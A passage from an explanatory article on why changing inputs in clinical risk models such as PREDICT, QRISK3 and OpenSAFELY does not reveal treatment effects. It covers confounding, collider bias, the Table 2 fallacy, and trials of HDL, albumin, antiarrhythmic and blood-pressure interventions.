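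Pylypchuk and colleagues work through the example of a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes who used to smoke. Her blood pressure is 135, she takes tablets for it, and her cholesterol ratio is 5. Her calculated risk is 5.11%. Without the terms for the tablets, the same calculation gives about 3.8%.

### Why treated patients look worse

This is not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets. Doctors prescribe them to people who seem likely to need them, and whatever prompted the prescription may also cause heart attacks. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where "indication" means the reason for treatment. If two women both have a blood pressure of 120, the one on tablets may have had a pressure of 160 for years before she started them, and her arteries may still be damaged. PREDICT has no input for past blood pressure or a diagnosis of hypertension, so the input for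 tablets carries some of that information.

A second problem would remain even if the records included every past reading. Tablets protect people largely by lowering their blood pressure, which makes current pressure a mediator. Comparing a treated and an untreated woman at the same current pressure therefore leaves out most of that benefit.

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) shows roughly how much each problem matters. The researchers refitted PREDICT to data from 453,451 people, then changed the inputs for those with untreated high blood pressure. Recording these people as taking tablets, with nothing else changed, multiplied their predicted risk by 1.41 on average. When the researchers also lowered the blood pressure entry to 130, as if the tablets had worked, the figure fell to 1.12. Their estimate of the treatment effect, taken from published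 reviews, was 0.73, so allowing for the drop in pressure closes less than half of the gap between 1.41 and 0.73. They consider an increase in risk implausible and attribute it to confounding that the recorded variables do not capture. Statistical correction using those variables did not remove the increase either.

If tablets multiply the risk of the woman with diabetes by 0.73 and the benefit disappears when she stops taking them, stopping would raise her risk from 5.1% to about 7.0%. With the box unticked, the calculator gives 3.8%, which would be about 3.2 percentage points too low.

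PREDICT still predicts risk well. When Pylypchuk and colleagues divided the patients into ten groups by predicted risk, each group's predicted and observed risks differed by no more than half a percentage point. They included the drugs because 33% of the women and 27% of the men already took at least one kind, and because patients who remain at high risk on treatment may need more of it. The positive weight is useful for that purpose, because a woman who takes the tablets is probably at higher risk than a woman who doesn't but whose other entries are the same.

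### Leaving out the treated, or the untreated

One might try to get the risk without tablets by fitting the model only to people who don't take them. This changes very little. With T = 0 for no tablets and X for the other inputs, a model of untreated people estimates

P(Y | T = 0, X = x)

which is also what the original PREDICT equation estimates when the box is unticked. The woman deciding whether to stop needs P(Y | do(T = 0), X = x), her risk if people like her, including those now on tablets, went without. The two agree only if treated and untreated people with the same entries would have fared alike without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues expect the restricted model to give their 75-year-old the same 11% or so, a figure that probably comes from relatively healthy women who never needed tablets.

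Dropping everyone who starts tablets later in the study adds another error, known as immortal time bias. A woman who has a heart attack in the second month, before a doctor has prescribed tablets, stays in the data, while a woman who remains well until she gets a prescription in the third year is dropped. Because the exclusion removes people partly for having stayed well, the estimated risk among those who remain is too high.

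Many developers instead restrict their data to people who received the treatment. A review that van Geloven and colleagues cite covers 58 studies of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs and sometimes the heart. All 58 included only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, also uses data only from people who had an operation, and patients whom surgeons turned down could differ from them in ways the score does not record.

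### Statins started after the prediction

QRISK3, the British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, does not adjust for treatment started during follow-up. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, its developers used the records of 7.89 million people, 363,565 of whom had an event. Many of them started statins, which lower cholesterol, and the model counts their outcomes as they occurred. The score therefore estimates risk under the prescribing habits of those years. Doctors use it to decide whether to prescribe a statin, but for that decision they need the patient's risk without one.

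Suppose people with a certain profile have an 11% risk of an event over ten years if they never take a statin, and statins cut that risk by a quarter. If such people spent 40% of the follow-up time on statins, about 9.9% would have an event (11% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25)). A new patient with this profile would then score 9.9%, because statins lowered the event rate among earlier patients like her. Lin and colleagues describe a threshold of 10% for offering a statin, so she might not be offered one, although her untreated risk is 11%.

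The size of this error in practice is less clear. Pylypchuk and colleagues tried to measure it for PREDICT, using dispensing records. The net share of follow-up time in which people had switched to drug treatment was 12% on average and about 20% at most. If one extra drug cuts risk by 25%, the model would underestimate risk by at most 5% in relative terms, such as 9.5% instead of a true 10%. They call these estimates tentative. The error could be larger for an untreated patient, because their figure offsets people who started drugs against people who stopped, and QRISK3's ten-year horizon leaves more time to start. Even so, the error from ignoring later treatment looks much smaller here than the error from switching the tablets box.

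The error can also change as doctors act on the scores. If they withhold statins from low scorers, those patients lose the care that kept their scores low. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox.

| How developers handle the treatment | Example | What the prediction describes | Tempting misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include it as an input | PREDICT, blood pressure tablets | Patients who happened to be on or off the treatment | Unticking the box shows the risk after stopping |
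| Restrict the data to treated or untreated people | EuroSCORE, heart surgery | Patients whom doctors chose to treat, or not to treat | The figure holds for anyone considering the treatment |
| Ignore it | QRISK3, statins started later | Patients under the care usual at the time | A low risk means that treatment is unnecessary |

### Smoking and death from Covid-19

The same questions arise when the "treatment" is a habit. In spring 2020, researchers working for England's National Health Service built OpenSAFELY, a secure system for analysing the general-practice records of about 40% of England's patients. In their paper *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) used the system to study 17,278,392 adults, of whom 10,926 died with Covid-19 between 1 February and 6 May.

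Before any adjustment, current smokers had a lower death rate than people who had never smoked, at about 24 per 100,000 compared with 45. But smokers are younger on average, and age strongly affects the risk of dying from this disease. Williamson and colleagues fitted several models, and the result for smoking depended on which other variables each model included.

| Other variables in the model | Hazard ratio, current against never smokers | 95% confidence interval |
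|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 | 1.05 to 1.23 |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| All recorded risk factors except ethnicity | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.97 |

Smoking is associated with a 14% higher hazard in the first model and an 11% lower hazard in the last. Williamson and colleagues attributed the change largely to adjustment for chronic respiratory disease. They warned against reading any of their estimates as causal effects, especially the one for smoking, because the full model adjusted for illnesses through which smoking probably causes harm. They thought the results did not support the idea, current at the time, that nicotine protects against Covid-19, but that any added risk from smoking was likely to be small. The hazard ratio for high blood pressure reversed in the same way, from 1.09 to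 0.89, mainly after adjustment for diabetes and obesity.

### Lung disease in two roles

If smoking damages the lungs and damaged lungs make Covid-19 deadlier, respiratory disease is a mediator. The full model compares smokers and non-smokers with the same recorded lung disease, so its estimate for smoking leaves out the harm done through lung disease. Although a study records all the inputs at the start, they can include a consequence of smoking, because a current smoker has usually smoked for years and the disease has had time to develop.

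Unless smoking protects people in some other way, removing a harmful route can lower the hazard ratio towards 1 but not below it. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that respiratory disease can also be a collider, and this could push the ratio below 1 even if smoking has no protective effect. People get lung disease from smoking or from other causes, such as an inherited weakness. A non-smoker with lung disease is more likely than a smoker with the disease to have one of these other causes, which may itself be dangerous.

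In an invented example with 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers, 100 people in each group carry a genetic factor that raises their risk of death from 1% to 3%. Neither smoking nor lung disease affects this risk, but both smoking and the genetic factor cause lung disease, which 38 of the non-smokers and 220 of the smokers have.

| | Non-smokers: share with the factor | Non-smokers: risk of death | Smokers: share with the factor | Smokers: risk of death |
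|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 | 1.20% | 100 of 1,000 | 1.20% |
| With lung disease | 20 of 38 | 2.05% | 40 of 220 | 1.36% |
| Without lung disease | 80 of 962 | 1.17% | 60 of 780 | 1.15% |

Smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to die overall, but among people with lung disease, smokers are one third less likely to die than non-smokers, and among people without it they are slightly less likely to die. A model that adjusts for lung disease but has no information on the factor would therefore make smoking look protective.

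Nobody knows how much of the OpenSAFELY result comes from this mechanism. Other data suggest that adjusting for lung disease is not the whole explanation. In *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Death in the United States*, current smokers already had a hazard ratio of 0.64 after adjustment for age and sex alone, and 0.57 after full adjustment. Perhaps some smokers quit when they fell ill, leaving the healthier ones in the "current" group. In *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, people recorded as smokers five years earlier had a higher risk of dying from Covid-19, which fits this idea. But they still had a lower risk of going to hospital with it, and that is harder to explain.

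### One table, several kinds of effect

Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, discussed the study as a case of the Table 2 fallacy, the error of reading every coefficient in a model as the same kind of effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, had described the error with a model of stroke:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

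They assume that age influences smoking, that both influence the chance of HIV infection, and that all three influence stroke. The model suits a study of HIV because it adjusts for the confounders, smoking and age. On these assumptions, β₁ is the total effect of HIV. But β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not run through HIV infection, and β₃ is only the part of age's effect that runs through neither smoking nor HIV. The table presents all three coefficients in the same way, and most readers would take them all for total effects.

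If an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke, a researcher who reports all three coefficients reports one correct effect and two misleading ones. β₁ is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only path from the unmeasured factor to HIV. β₂ is now confounded by that factor. β₃ is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking. This makes smoking a collider between them, and adjusting for it creates a false link from age to stroke.

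The OpenSAFELY results for age show the milder version of the problem. Compared with people in their fifties, those aged 80 or over had 38 times the hazard of death after adjustment for sex, and 21 times after full adjustment. Neither figure is a mistake, but the second leaves out much of the risk that comes with the illnesses of old age.

Westreich and Greenland recommend stating which kind of effect each number represents and fitting a separate model for each effect. A SHAP plot makes the fallacy easier to commit than a table does, because it puts all of a model's features on one scale and sorts them.

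The OpenSAFELY researchers answered their critics in *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*. They defended the study as a descriptive analysis, done quickly in an emergency, which they hoped would lead to prediction tools and proper causal studies. That is a fair defence, since the paper's warning was explicit, but a government still used the numbers for another purpose.

### What happened in France

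Van Geloven and colleagues write that policymakers believed smoking was protective and that France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policies as a result. The documented events, however, concern people with chronic diseases. Since May 2020, French employees at high risk from Covid-19 had been entitled to stay at home on paid furlough. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, a decree of 29 August removed seven of the eleven qualifying criteria. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Retour à tous les critères de vulnérabilité* (2020) does not list smokers among those who lost the entitlement, who were people over 65 and people with past cardiovascular disease, poorly controlled diabetes, chronic respiratory disease or obesity.

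*Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports, however, that the French government cited only the OpenSAFELY study in support of the change. On 15 October France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, suspended the new criteria because it found the choice of diseases to keep on the list neither coherent nor sufficiently justified (*Suspension des nouveaux critères de vulnérabilité au covid-19*, 2020).

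This is a strange use of the study, because most of these conditions had hazard ratios above 1 even in the full model: 1.63 for chronic respiratory disease, 1.17 for chronic heart disease and 1.95 for poorly controlled diabetes. Only high blood pressure, which Westreich and colleagues also name among the excluded conditions, had a ratio below 1.

Even the ratios above 1 may have been too low for this decision. When Williamson and colleagues ended follow-up on 6 April, before social distancing could have had much effect on deaths, the ratio rose to 1.86 for respiratory disease and 1.37 for heart disease. They suggest that people at high risk followed the advice to stay at home more closely than others. If so, protection partly explains the lower ratios over the longer follow-up, as with asthma and pneumonia, and those ratios are a poor reason to withdraw it.

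Westreich and colleagues also point out that the study's outcome, death from Covid-19, combined the risk of catching the disease with the risk of dying once infected. If people with lung disease are half as likely to become infected because they are careful, but four times as likely to die once infected, their overall risk of dying from Covid-19 is only doubled (0.5 × 4 = 2). An employee with lung disease who has to return to a crowded workplace loses some of the benefit of being careful but is still four times as likely to die if infected.

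### Who gets into the data

OpenSAFELY at least included everyone registered with the participating practices, whether or not they had taken a Covid-19 test. Other pandemic models relied on volunteers who reported their symptoms through a phone app. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a model that uses data from such an app to predict infection risk, with exercise as an input. They suppose that inactive people are more likely to use the app, and so are people who have symptoms or have met somebody infected. App use is then a collider, and the data include only people who use the app.

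Suppose exercise has no effect on infection, and 100 of 1,000 active people and 100 of 1,000 inactive people are infected. Among inactive people, 60 of the infected and 450 of the uninfected use the app. Among active people, 50 of the infected use it but only 90 of the uninfected, since healthy active people have little reason to use it. The infection rate among app users is then 12% for inactive people (60 of 510) and 36% for active people (50 of 140). The model would be accurate for app users, but anyone who took it as advice would avoid exercise.

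The published version of the paper replaces this thought experiment with a real pattern that doctors call the obesity paradox. Several models fitted to heart patients predict a lower risk of death for obese patients than for others. Obesity is a common cause of heart disease, so a thin heart patient is more likely to have developed it for some other reason, perhaps a genetic one. That other cause may be more dangerous, and gaining weight would not remove it.

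Selection can also distort the size of a real effect. UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 volunteers, enrolled only 5.5% of the people it invited, and smokers were under-represented. A team that used its data to predict head and neck cancer suggested that dentists could use the estimates when talking to patients about smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Van Geloven and colleagues object that better-off people, and possibly those with fewer biological risks, were more likely to join, which could create links between habits and cancer among the volunteers. Stopping smoking is still good advice because much other evidence supports it, but the drop in a patient's estimated risk when the dentist changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" is less trustworthy.

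### When switching an input is legitimate

It is always acceptable to change an input to correct a mistake or to see the predicted risk of a different kind of patient. The resulting change in predicted risk can be read as the effect of an action only if the other inputs form a valid adjustment set for the one that changes. For most models nobody has checked this, because developers choose inputs for their predictive value.

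Still, reading effects off a risk model sometimes gives reasonable answers. Lin and colleagues note that Hingorani and Vallance recommended the practice more than twenty years ago and found its results consistent with randomised trials in the cases they examined. In the PREDICT data, the results are mixed.

| Change to the inputs | Predicted risk multiplied by | Estimate from published studies |
|---|---|---|
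| Current smoker to ex-smoker | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| High systolic pressure lowered to 130, without tablets | 0.70 | 0.65 for each 10 mmHg |
| High cholesterol ratio lowered to 3.5, without drugs | 0.73 | 0.75 for each 1 mmol/L of LDL cholesterol |
| Cholesterol-lowering drug added, ratio unchanged | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Cholesterol-lowering drug added, ratio lowered to 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The smoking figure is roughly right, although it exaggerates the benefit. The median smoker's risk falls from 3.9% to 2.5% when the smoking input is changed, but only to 2.8% with the published estimate. One likely reason is that the ex-smokers in the records include people who gave up long ago, whereas the patient would be giving up today. The close agreement for pressure and cholesterol is partly luck, since the published figures are for fixed reductions, while the patients' reductions varied. Outside studies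 were needed to show which input changes gave trustworthy estimates, because nothing in the model's output distinguishes the smoking box from the tablets box.

Before relying on a switch, a clinician needs to know more than whether the model predicts well. The developers should have recorded why people receive the treatment. The input should describe the action being considered, such as starting tablets now, rather than a state that some patients have been in for years. If the action would change other inputs, as tablets change blood pressure, a switch that leaves those inputs alone shows at most part of the effect.

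In a model fitted to a randomised trial, the treatment input meets the first condition by design, at least for a treatment given at the start of the trial. The trial did not randomise patients' smoking or cholesterol, so those inputs need the same scrutiny as in any other model.

Some calculators avoid the problem by taking the treatment effect from trials. They estimate a patient's risk with an ordinary prediction model and multiply it by the risk ratio from the trials, so tablets with a ratio of 0.73 reduce a 10% risk to 7.3%. This at least gets the direction of the effect right, but it assumes that the trial result applies to the patient and that the 10% is the risk without treatment. An estimate from a model like QRISK3 already includes some of the benefit of later treatment, so the multiplication counts that part of the benefit twice.

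## Strong predictors that trials tested as treatment targets

A calculator that multiplies a predicted risk by a trial result requires a trial, and nobody has run one for most features in most prediction models. But for a few strong predictors, public funders and drug companies have paid for large trials in which doctors changed the predictor in randomly chosen patients. Some of these treatments killed people, some made no difference, and some are now among the most useful in medicine.

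Epidemiologists found these predictors by following large groups of people and fitting ordinary regression models, not by ranking features with SHAP. The trial results are still relevant to SHAP, because SHAP plots, like these regressions, reflect associations among observed patients. If anything, the evidence for these predictors was stronger than a SHAP plot, since many studies had found the same associations and biologists could explain them. But researchers chose these predictors because they already had reasons to expect a benefit, so the trials' success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the top feature in a new model would make a good target.

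### Premature heartbeats after a heart attack

In the 1980s, about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, half of them suddenly, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. A disturbed heart rhythm probably caused the sudden deaths. One sign of high risk was frequent premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor, often treated with drugs, for both sudden and non-sudden cardiac death. Doctors reasoned that a premature beat might set off the fatal rhythm, so suppressing the beats should save lives.

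Earlier trials had given little support to this idea. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and they have many other effects on the heart. But most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of 500 patients. It showed that researchers could recruit such patients and adjust their doses, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987.

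Before randomising anyone, the doctors tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose premature beats a drug suppressed. The trial therefore included only people in whom treatment improved the predictor. The researchers then gave some of them encainide or flecainide and the rest a placebo. In April 1989 the safety board found 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo in the interim results, and CAST stopped both drugs. According to the final count reported in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months, which is one extra death for every 21 people treated.

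Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly a new heart attack with shock, killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Non-fatal events were equally common in both groups, which suggests that the drugs made some episodes deadlier without making them more frequent. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

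The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. Longer treatment brought no benefit to make up for this.

CAST does not prove that premature beats are harmless. Suppressing them may have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused a larger number in another way. Or the beats may be a by-product of scarred heart muscle, which would remain dangerous without them. The trial cannot separate these possibilities, but it settled whether its patients should take the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning for people who have had a heart attack but argues that doctors later applied it too widely, extending it without direct evidence to people with other kinds of heart disease. The objection is fair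 because a trial measures the effect of a particular treatment in particular patients.

### HDL cholesterol

HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from artery walls, and people with more cholesterol in these particles have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) combined population studies and found that each extra 0.39 mmol/L of HDL cholesterol was associated with 30% lower odds of a heart attack.

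Several companies developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. The first to reach a large outcome trial, torcetrapib, had a spectacular effect on the predictor. In the ILLUMINATE trial, all patients took a statin and half also took torcetrapib, which raised their HDL by 72% and lowered their LDL by 25%. For someone with an HDL of 1.2 mmol/L, a 72% rise adds 0.86. If the association were a causal effect, this rise alone would multiply the odds of a heart attack by

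0.70^(0.86 / 0.39) ≈ 0.45

The treatment was expected to prevent more than half of all heart attacks. Instead, cardiovascular events rose by 25% and deaths by 58% (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), and the investigators ended the trial early.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Main outcome, relative to control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
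| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE (2007) | 15,067 | Up 72% | Down 25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES (2012) | 15,871 | Up about 30% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Niacin with laropiprant, HPS2-THRIVE (2014) | 25,673 | Up 0.16 mmol/L | Down 0.25 mmol/L | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL (2017) | 30,449 | Up 104% | Non-HDL cholesterol down 18% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

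Dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, tested HDL more cleanly because it hardly changed LDL. The trial's patients had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. SOLACI (2012), the Latin American society of interventional cardiology, commented that a drug's laboratory effects had again not led to the expected clinical results.

Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL by a different route. The HPS2-THRIVE trial tested it with laropiprant, which reduces the flushing that niacin causes. The combination did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events, and it caused serious side effects, including new cases of diabetes. A smaller trial, AIM-HIGH, had already found no benefit from adding niacin to a statin.

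### Genes that raise HDL

Voight and colleagues looked for the effect of HDL without using a drug. Their method, Mendelian randomisation, relies on parents passing on their gene variants at random. If a variant raises HDL and has no other relevant effect, carriers and non-carriers resemble the two groups of a trial, except that the "treatment" lasts for life. Petroaie and colleagues report that C-reactive protein failed a test of this kind.

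About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Their HDL is 0.14 mmol/L higher than other people's. If the association between HDL and heart attacks is causal, this difference should reduce their risk of a heart attack by 13%. In 20 studies with 20,913 heart-attack patients and 95,407 other people, carriers' odds ratio for a heart attack was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11). Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants into a score and ran the same test on LDL to check the method.

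| Difference of one standard deviation | Odds ratio in population studies | Odds ratio from genetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| Higher LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

Larger datasets did not support the simple conclusion that HDL has no effect. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, tested the endothelial lipase variant again in 122,733 people with coronary disease and 424,528 without it. Carriers had 10% lower odds of the disease (odds ratio 0.90, 0.86 to 0.95), a value barely inside the earlier confidence interval. But variants of two other genes, *LCAT* and *LIPC*, raised HDL and were associated with a higher risk (odds ratio 1.28 for each standard deviation of HDL).

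So the same change in the blood test can accompany a lower or a higher risk, depending on what produced it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that HDL cholesterol stands in for how well HDL particles remove cholesterol from artery walls, which laboratories do not routinely measure. Blocking endothelial lipase may improve this removal, whereas the other two changes make the particles carry more cholesterol without improving it. This explanation is plausible but not established. The endothelial lipase variant is also a less clean test than it first seemed, because *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links it to higher triglycerides, another kind of blood fat.

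Confounding probably accounts for part of the original association too. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* points to the metabolic syndrome, a cluster that includes abdominal obesity, high blood pressure and insulin resistance. These problems tend to accompany low HDL and can damage the arteries whatever happens to HDL.

### Albumin in cirrhosis

The invented hospital in the first section gave albumin to everyone whose level was low, and nobody benefited. Real doctors have tried much the same thing in cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver. The liver makes all of the body's albumin, so the level falls as the liver fails. In *Long‐Term Albumin Therapy in Cirrhosis With Ascites*, Juanola and Ginès (2026) call the albumin level one of the strongest prognostic markers in the disease. It is also part of the Child–Pugh score, which doctors use to grade cirrhosis.

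There were better reasons to try albumin than its prognostic value. The protein helps keep fluid in the bloodstream and affects inflammation and the immune system. Hercun and Sherker (2021) list three situations in which infusions are standard care: infection of the fluid in the abdomen, drainage of large amounts of that fluid, and a form of kidney failure that accompanies liver failure. In each, a complication or procedure prompts the infusion, regardless of the patient's risk ranking. But according to *Clinical Progress Note*, hospitals also commonly give albumin just to raise a low level.

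The ATTIRE trial tested this practice in 777 people in hospital with decompensated cirrhosis, the stage at which complications such as fluid in the abdomen appear, and albumin levels below 30 g/L. The researchers randomly assigned them to standard care or to albumin infusions for up to two weeks, with a target level of 35 g/L. The infusion group received a median of 200 g of albumin each, ten times as much as the standard-care group, and their levels rose to 30 g/L or more. *Current Approaches to the Treatment of Hepatorenal Syndrome* reports that 29.7% of the infusion group developed an infection or kidney dysfunction or died, compared with 30.2% under standard care (odds ratio 0.98, 0.71 to 1.33). Severe or life-threatening adverse events were more common with the infusions.

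ATTIRE is strong evidence against correcting a low albumin level during a short hospital stay. It doesn't rule out a benefit from months of treatment, which three other trials have examined.

| Trial | Patients | Albumin given | Did the blood level rise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 431 | 40 g a week for up to 18 months, with a higher starting dose | Yes, by 6 to 8 g/L | Deaths 38% lower (hazard ratio 0.62, 0.40 to 0.95) |
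| MACHT | 196 | 40 g every two weeks, with the drug midodrine | Not significantly | No difference in complications or survival |
| PRECIOSA | 410 | Up to 100 g about every ten days for a year | Not a registered outcome | Death or transplant 33.5% against 38.6% (hazard ratio 0.80, 0.58 to 1.10) |

*Efficacy of albumin use in decompensated cirrhosis and real‐world adoption in Australia* gives the blood albumin levels for ANSWER and MACHT. The level hardly changed in MACHT, so that trial shows little about the value of raising it. ANSWER is more encouraging, but patients and doctors knew who was getting albumin, and Juanola and Ginès point out that weekly hospital visits gave the albumin group closer supervision. That supervision alone could have saved lives.

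PRECIOSA, reported in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Prevention of Mortality with Long-Term Administration of Human Albumin* (2025), used a similar strategy. The interval runs from a 42% reduction in the hazard to a 10% increase, so the results neither confirm nor refute the benefit. Long-term albumin may well help some patients.

A later analysis of ANSWER found a survival benefit only in patients whose albumin started below 32 g/L. If this holds up, a low level would help doctors choose whom to treat, which is a different claim from saying that it predicts death. Juanola and Ginès want a new trial before doctors use the level to guide treatment, because the researchers made this comparison after the trial had ended.

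### LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

LDL cholesterol is the clearest case of a strong predictor that turned out to be a good treatment target. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, major vascular events such as heart attacks and strokes fell by 22%, and deaths from any cause by 10%.

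These results alone could reflect some other property of statins. The case for LDL itself is that lowering it in different ways has the same effect. Ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors, which help the liver clear LDL from the blood, have both reduced cardiovascular events in large trials. Voight and colleagues also examined ten genetic variants that raise LDL, in different parts of the genome, and found that nine significantly increased the risk of a heart attack. For HDL, by contrast, the result depended on the gene.

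The main evidence for treating blood pressure more intensively comes from SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015. It enrolled 9,361 people with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg and a raised cardiovascular risk, but without diabetes. Doctors aimed for a pressure below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. After a year, the averages were 121 and 136. Heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related events occurred in 1.65% of the intensive group per year, compared with 2.19% of the other group (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.64 to 0.89). Deaths from any cause were 27% lower in the intensive group, but fainting and acute kidney injury were more common.

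A similar trial in people with type 2 diabetes, ACCORD, had found a smaller reduction in events, which could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.88, 0.73 to 1.06). In both trials, doctors could choose among several drugs to reach the target. The trials therefore come closer than most to testing blood pressure itself, because effects specific to any one drug matter less. They still don't show that every way of lowering blood pressure is beneficial, since severe bleeding also lowers it.

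### Changing a feature and giving a treatment

No doctor can set someone's HDL to a chosen value, as do(X = x) assumes. A doctor can only give a drug that changes HDL along with other things. A rough way to write the effect of the drug is

log(RR) = β × ΔX + δ

where RR is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, ΔX is how far the drug moves the feature, β is the effect of each unit of the feature, and δ is everything else the drug does. A trial measures RR and ΔX. It cannot separate β from δ, because any shortfall in the benefit could come from either. Comparing drugs that move the same feature by different routes helps, since they share β but not δ. Even this assumes that one unit of the feature has the same effect however the change comes about, and the HDL genes give reason to doubt it.

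Anacetrapib blocks the same protein as torcetrapib and doubled HDL in the REVEAL trial, yet it reduced major coronary events by only 9%, from 11.8% to 10.8% of patients over about four years. It also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 0.44 mmol/L. Based on the statin trials, that reduction would be expected to multiply the event rate by 0.78^0.44, or about 0.90, and the observed figure was 0.91. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol can therefore explain the whole benefit without any contribution from the rise in HDL.

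By the same calculation, torcetrapib should have multiplied the event rate by about 0.88 in a patient whose LDL started at 2 mmol/L and fell by a quarter. The observed ratio was 1.25, so something else about the drug, or about blocking CETP this way, must have multiplied the rate by about 1.4.

Higher blood pressure could explain some of the harm, because torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 5.4 mmHg. In the genetic data of Thomas and colleagues, each extra 1 mmHg is associated with 3.7% higher odds of coronary disease, so 5.4 mmHg would raise the odds by about 22%. But that figure is for a lifelong difference, and a rise lasting a year or two should do less damage. Blood pressure therefore probably doesn't explain all of the harm, especially as deaths from non-cardiovascular causes also increased.

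The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This does not rule out the rise in pressure as a cause of deaths, because patients were not randomly assigned to larger or smaller rises. Patients with weak hearts, for example, may be unable to produce a large rise and are also more likely to die.

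The same caution applies to the trial's finding that deaths were more common among torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell sharply. This pattern suggests that the harm came through aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. The explanation is plausible because the drug did raise aldosterone, but the investigators could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. The REVEAL results make a general harm from blocking CETP less likely, though they do not rule out one specific to torcetrapib.

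A risk calculator with no input for torcetrapib would predict a lower risk for a patient taking it, but patients who took the drug in the trial had 25% more events. Suppose a patient has a total cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L, including 1.2 of HDL and 2.0 of LDL. The ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, which calculators such as PREDICT use, is 3.3. If torcetrapib has its average effect and the remaining cholesterol stays the same, the ratio falls to 2.1. The lower ratio reduces the patient's predicted risk, and the small rise in blood pressure offsets only part of that reduction.

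## Diabetes and carbohydrate intake: what a better attribution method can and cannot repair

Because trials take years, some researchers have instead tried to improve the explanations, so that a feature gets no credit for merely being a proxy for something else. Their methods correct faults in SHAP, but each depends on assumptions about cause and effect that cannot be derived from the model.

### Breakfast before a glucose test

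Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start with a patient who is about to have a blood test for diabetes and ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrate on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and blood glucose follows the equation

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

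Here diabetes is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The causal diagram is

carbohydrate → glucose ← diabetes

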